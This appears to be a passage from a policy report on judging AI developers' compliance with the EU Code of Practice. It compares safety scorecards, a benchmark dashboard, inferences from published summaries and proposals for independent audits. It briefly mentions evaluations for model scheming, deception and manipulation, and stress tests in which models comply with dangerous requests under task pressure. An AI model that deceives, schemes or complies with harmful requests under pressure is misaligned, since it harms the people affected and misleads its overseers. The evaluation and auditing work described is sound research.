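Four of the five developers had not signed the Code, so this does not show that all five fell short of it. The fifth, xAI, had signed the safety chapter, but the comparison covered Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, before the duties began. The comparison therefore includes no signatory that said nothing about a model the duties already covered. Google's entry concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also predates the duties, so Google got credit for describing something it was not yet required to provide.

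The wording of the appendix also makes assessment difficult. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which introduces a policy memo written with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art, who should help decide, or how to resolve competing claims. An outsider can see that Anthropic gave its model tools in a biology test, but has no agreed standard for judging whether they were the right tools.

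In a similar sheet, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' safety frameworks with the Code's requirements on safety mitigations and security. It used Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and OpenAI's of April 2025. Both predate the final Code, so any gaps between them and the Code may not exist in the companies' later confidential Frameworks.

#### The 2026 edition

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. Meta had gone from giving no information on elicitation to giving a fairly detailed account. It reported, for example, that it gave its model Muse Spark up to 30 attempts at hacking challenges. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 was clearer than its GPT-5 card about which techniques the company had used in which areas of risk.

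The institute also recorded which dangers each company had tested for. These entries are more relevant to the Code than the November ones because the models are newer:

- Mistral AI, which has signed the Code, mentioned no tests of Mistral Large 3 in any of the five areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation.
- xAI reported some tests of Grok 4.1 on weapons knowledge, hacking and deception, but none on automated AI research.
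- OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 did not mention manipulation.

OpenAI's EU summary also lacks a risk tier for manipulation, so two of its public documents have the same gap. This makes it more plausible that the confidential texts have it too. But OpenAI may have assessed manipulation for the AI Office and left that assessment out of the card.

The institute gave the evidence to seven independent experts in AI safety and governance. Each expert graded companies from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise, and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

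Only two of the six domains, Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, closely match the contents of a Model Report and a Framework. The others cover topics such as military contracts, whistleblowing policies and research on extreme risks, so a company could improve its overall grade without changing anything it sends to the AI Office. The institute gave the experts the relevant passages of the Code as background and told them that these were not an official grading rubric, so an F does not mean that the experts found a breach of the Code.

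Developers could give their own account in a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. For this edition, the institute had refined two questions about each outside tester's financial and governance ties to the company, which bear on the independence that the Code requires. Companies that answered those two questions therefore told the public something close to what signatories must tell the AI Office.

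xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F. The reviewers had other reasons for marking it down, including gaps in its tests, but some of the fall could reflect having less information. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful, and it could not assess how well they protect their model weights, which is the subject of one of the Code's ten commitments.

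#### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI graded only safety frameworks, but in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Seven of them have signed the Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The lead author, Lily Stelling, also led the mapping of the draft Code.

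The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion and weighted the results by importance. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than loose ones ("we may consider"). Two other researchers reviewed the initial scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The researchers calculated that a company could raise its score to 54%, three times the median, by copying the best existing practice on each criterion.

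The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Yet the Code expects signatories to make someone responsible for monitoring risk and someone else responsible for assurance. Signatories may have named these people in their confidential Frameworks, in which case their public scores understate what they have told the AI Office.

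Stelling and colleagues found that no company published estimates of probability and severity for its risk scenarios, although the Code requires signatories to include them in Model Reports. In August 2025, Campos had predicted that companies would give governments their estimates but leave them out of public summaries, because a sentence such as "the odds of someone misusing this model to kill more than a thousand people are between 1% and 10%" would be terrible publicity.

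Stelling and colleagues list several limits of their method. They looked for commitments without judging their quality, so a company could score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold was far too high. A company could also gain points by pasting in passages from METR's example Framework.

Companies may also fail to do what they promise. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share its test results. xAI later published a card dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the release.

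For Anthropic, the researchers scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, because the older policy was more comprehensive. That was sensible for a study of voluntary commitments, but the compliance framework is more likely to resemble what Anthropic sends to the AI Office.

Reasonable choices about what to count can even change the order of the companies. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also placed Google ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only explicit promises, and that Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail while Google uses more discretionary language. The other two scorecards also covered research and model cards.

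### Testing the models instead

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, avoided the problem of missing documents by testing the models. They sorted 19 public benchmarks into the Code's four risks, selected 1,188 test items and ran them on 18 models.

Many developers will have trained their models on text that includes public benchmarks, so a model may have seen the questions before. To reduce this problem, the researchers excluded the original version of each item from the final score. They scored the model on four altered versions, such as ones with different wording or framing, and on a longer simulated scenario with invented documents and pressure to complete a task. Where an item had no fixed answer, two other language models graded the response.

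The results depend heavily on how the researchers combine the scores. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in all four altered versions, scoring 100 each time, but complies in the scenario and scores 0. Its average for the item is 80, while its worst-case score is 0. Across the 18 models, scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted only the worst case. The worst case is often more relevant to a safety assessment because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

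Users of the dashboard can also adjust the score for the model's general capability. The score is then s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability, and w is the weight that the user gives to capability. With w at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 50 gets about 63, while a weaker model with a safety score of 70 and a capability of 20 gets about 75. The adjustment reflects the idea that a well-behaved but powerful model could still do more damage than a weak one that misbehaves.

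The table compares three of these assessments for the nine companies that both the Future of Life Institute and the dashboard cover. Higher dashboard scores mean safer behaviour.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Future of Life Institute: Risk Assessment | Future of Life Institute: Safety Frameworks | Stelling and colleagues: framework | Emmerson and colleagues: model tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
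| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | 34% | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | 33% | 67.5 |
| Google | Yes | C+ | C | 20% | 50.9 |
| Meta | No | D+ | C- | 21% | 33.9 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D- | D | 16% | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | No | F | D- | Not scored | 59.3 |
| Alibaba | No | F | D- | Not scored | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | Not scored | 31.6 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | F | F | Not scored | 17.9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column and Mistral does badly wherever it has a score. The methods give similar results for these companies but very different results for those in between. xAI and Z.ai have poor grades for their documents, but their models did better in the tests than Google's. Some companies may therefore do more safety work than they describe, or at least train their models to refuse more often.

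The tests cannot replace a Model Report. They mostly measure how a released model responds to harmful requests. A Model Report must also cover what the model could do without its safeguards, and outsiders rarely have access to a version without them. A model that refuses every question about pathogens could score very well on these tests and still be dangerous if someone stole its weights.

The measurements are also less reliable for some risks than for others. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, and the share was lowest for harmful manipulation. Seven of the nine companies had their lowest score on that risk. The manipulation results are useful because companies publish little on the subject, but they deserve the most caution.

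Emmerson and colleagues state that the dashboard does not measure legal compliance. In their test with 21 volunteers, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the volunteers rated their own understanding, but the result suggests that many readers would take a good score on "the Code's four risks" to mean that a company was following the Code.

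### What a summary proves about the full text

Suppose the Code required ten items in a report and a company's public summary covered six. The full report might contain only those six, or all ten. The summary therefore shows the minimum the company told the AI Office, but only if the full report includes everything in the summary.

An outsider can't estimate the other four items from the six that are visible, because companies choose what to publish and are more likely to leave out sensitive or embarrassing items than others. Seeing six of the ten items therefore doesn't show that the full report is 60% complete.

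Outsiders also can't use the summaries to rank companies. Suppose the first company's summary covers six items and another's covers three. The first company's full report could contain six to ten items and the second's three to ten, so the second company might have sent the AI Office a complete report and the first an incomplete one. Because any full report could contain all ten items, comparing the number of items in two summaries can never prove which company told the regulator more.

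Even the minimum does not hold if the summary overstates what the company did. A company might write in its public summary that "independent experts tested the model for hacking ability", but explain in the full report that the experts were former employees who had two days to test and no access to the version without safeguards. The item would appear in both texts but look stronger in the summary. If one of the six published items is missing from the full report, the range becomes five to nine.

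A report can disclose all ten items and still not comply with the Code, because the tests were poor or the safety margin was too small. In principle, anywhere from zero to ten of the items could meet the Code's standard, whatever the summary shows.

Counting items also gives companies a reason to publish less, because critics can attack each published detail. Campos, for example, criticised Anthropic for changing its security standard shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered threats from insiders. Anthropic said that it had changed its mind about the risk. Campos suspected that the company had also found the old standard too hard to meet in time, although he preferred a changed commitment to a broken one. A company that had kept its security plans private could have made the same change without anyone noticing.

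Scorers can reduce this effect by marking companies down for missing information, as SaferAI does when it gives 0% for a missing item. But that treats a company that does good work privately like one that does nothing. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies with strong internal practices and few documents, but argue that their criteria cover things companies ought to publish anyway.

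### Inference from silence

Sometimes there is no summary to count. The absence could have at least four explanations, and different evidence would support each of them:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has no model that the duties cover yet | Its models fall below the compute threshold, or all reached the market before 2 August 2025 | The Commission lists a newer model as having systemic risk |
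| The model is "similarly safe or safer" | The company names a reference model, and public benchmark scores are no higher than that model's | Much higher scores on hacking or biology tests |
| The company thinks publication is unnecessary | A public explanation, or a record of the decision that the AI Office can request | An earlier statement by the company that such summaries are necessary |
| The company has broken its commitment | A finding by the Commission, or testimony from an employee | A summary that turns up under another title |

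The first two explanations are the easiest for outsiders to test. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. If a model is on the list, the company can't claim that the model falls outside the rules, although an older model may still have until August 2027 to comply. A model's absence from the list is weaker evidence, because the Commission might not have added a new release yet.

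Researchers can also run public benchmarks on a new model and on its likely reference model. Google has reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and reached the "alert threshold", which is meant to give warning before a model reaches a danger level. That would make it harder to use the older model as a reference for cyber offence. But Google might still be able to use it, because the Code allows small increases that leave the risk materially unchanged, or it might have chosen another reference model.

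The other two explanations, that the company carefully considered publication and decided against it or that it forgot, are very hard to tell apart from outside. The AI Office could ask for the dated record of the decision, which would support the company if it was written before the release but not if it was written in the week after the Office's letter. The dispute over the word "necessary" in Measure 10.2 also makes a breach difficult to establish.

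Mistral very probably has a model with systemic risk. Stelling and colleagues list it among the companies that promised a framework in Seoul and had not published one, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to do so. Mistral may have sent the AI Office a full Framework and concluded that it did not need to publish a summary. Not publishing looks bad beside the documents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it does not show whether Mistral sent the AI Office a Framework. Outsiders can say with more confidence that Mistral broke its Seoul promise, because that commitment called for publication, but the commitment is separate from the Code.

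A company's silence is stronger evidence that it broke the rules if silence is less common among companies that follow them. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company should have published a summary and failed to. If 90% of companies that have met their obligations would also stay silent, the company's silence raises the chance only to about 11%. If only 30% of them would, it raises the chance to about 27%. No signatory is known to have labelled a text as its Model Report summary, so the absence of one is almost no evidence about any particular company. Several have published safety frameworks, so the absence of a framework is somewhat stronger evidence.

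OpenAI's case shows the risk of drawing confident conclusions. In April 2026, an observer might have concluded that the company would never publish an EU summary of its Framework, but it published one a month later. Outsiders still don't know whether OpenAI had earlier considered publication unnecessary, was slow to prepare the text, or changed its mind after talking to the AI Office.

### Audits by people with access

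More evidence of the same kind would not solve these problems, because the decisive documents are confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors see non-public material, check whether companies' safety claims are true, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. They compare this to financial auditing, in which accountants examine a company's private records and investors read only the accountants' opinion.

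The proposal goes well beyond the external evaluation that the Code requires, in which outside evaluators mainly test a model for particular risks. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. They would need access to the inside of the model, the training process, records of decisions and of how the company allocates its computing power, and staff for interviews. If a company claimed that its safety team could stop a release, for instance, an auditor could read the minutes of the last three release decisions and ask the team whether anyone had ever overruled it.

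Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit proves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of what outside assessors do today. The auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. The researchers recommend it as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more access, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. The researchers want the leading companies to reach it soon.
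- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would take still less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers say that neither level is feasible yet.

The extra access would add risk, because every auditor who reads a security plan could leak it. To limit this risk, the researchers suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a shortened version. The public would still read only a summary, but someone other than the company would have written its conclusions.

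The hardest part of outside assessment is keeping auditors independent. Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them, because it could hire a more lenient auditor next time or later offer them a job. Developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information, usually through contracts that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that all companies use standard terms, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for new ways of paying auditors and for a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

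The proposal's listed authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already test models, and of UL Solutions, a product-testing company. All three organizations could benefit from a growing market for audits. Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, who helped to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, are also listed as authors, but their involvement does not make the proposal part of EU policy. According to the paper, most of its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

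An audit could solve the problem of the six published items without revealing any secrets. An auditor who read both the full report and its summary might find that the full report contained nine of the ten items, that it lacked a safety margin for hacking, and that one sentence in the summary was more favourable than the evidence. A company could arrange this now, because nothing in the Code stops it from showing its Model Report to an auditor.

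At AAL-1, though, the auditor would rely largely on what the company supplied. They could confirm that the summary matched the report, but would have much less basis for saying that the report was accurate. If the company had left an unflattering test out of both documents, the two could still match. To find that test, the auditor would need the computing records or a conversation with the engineer who ran it.
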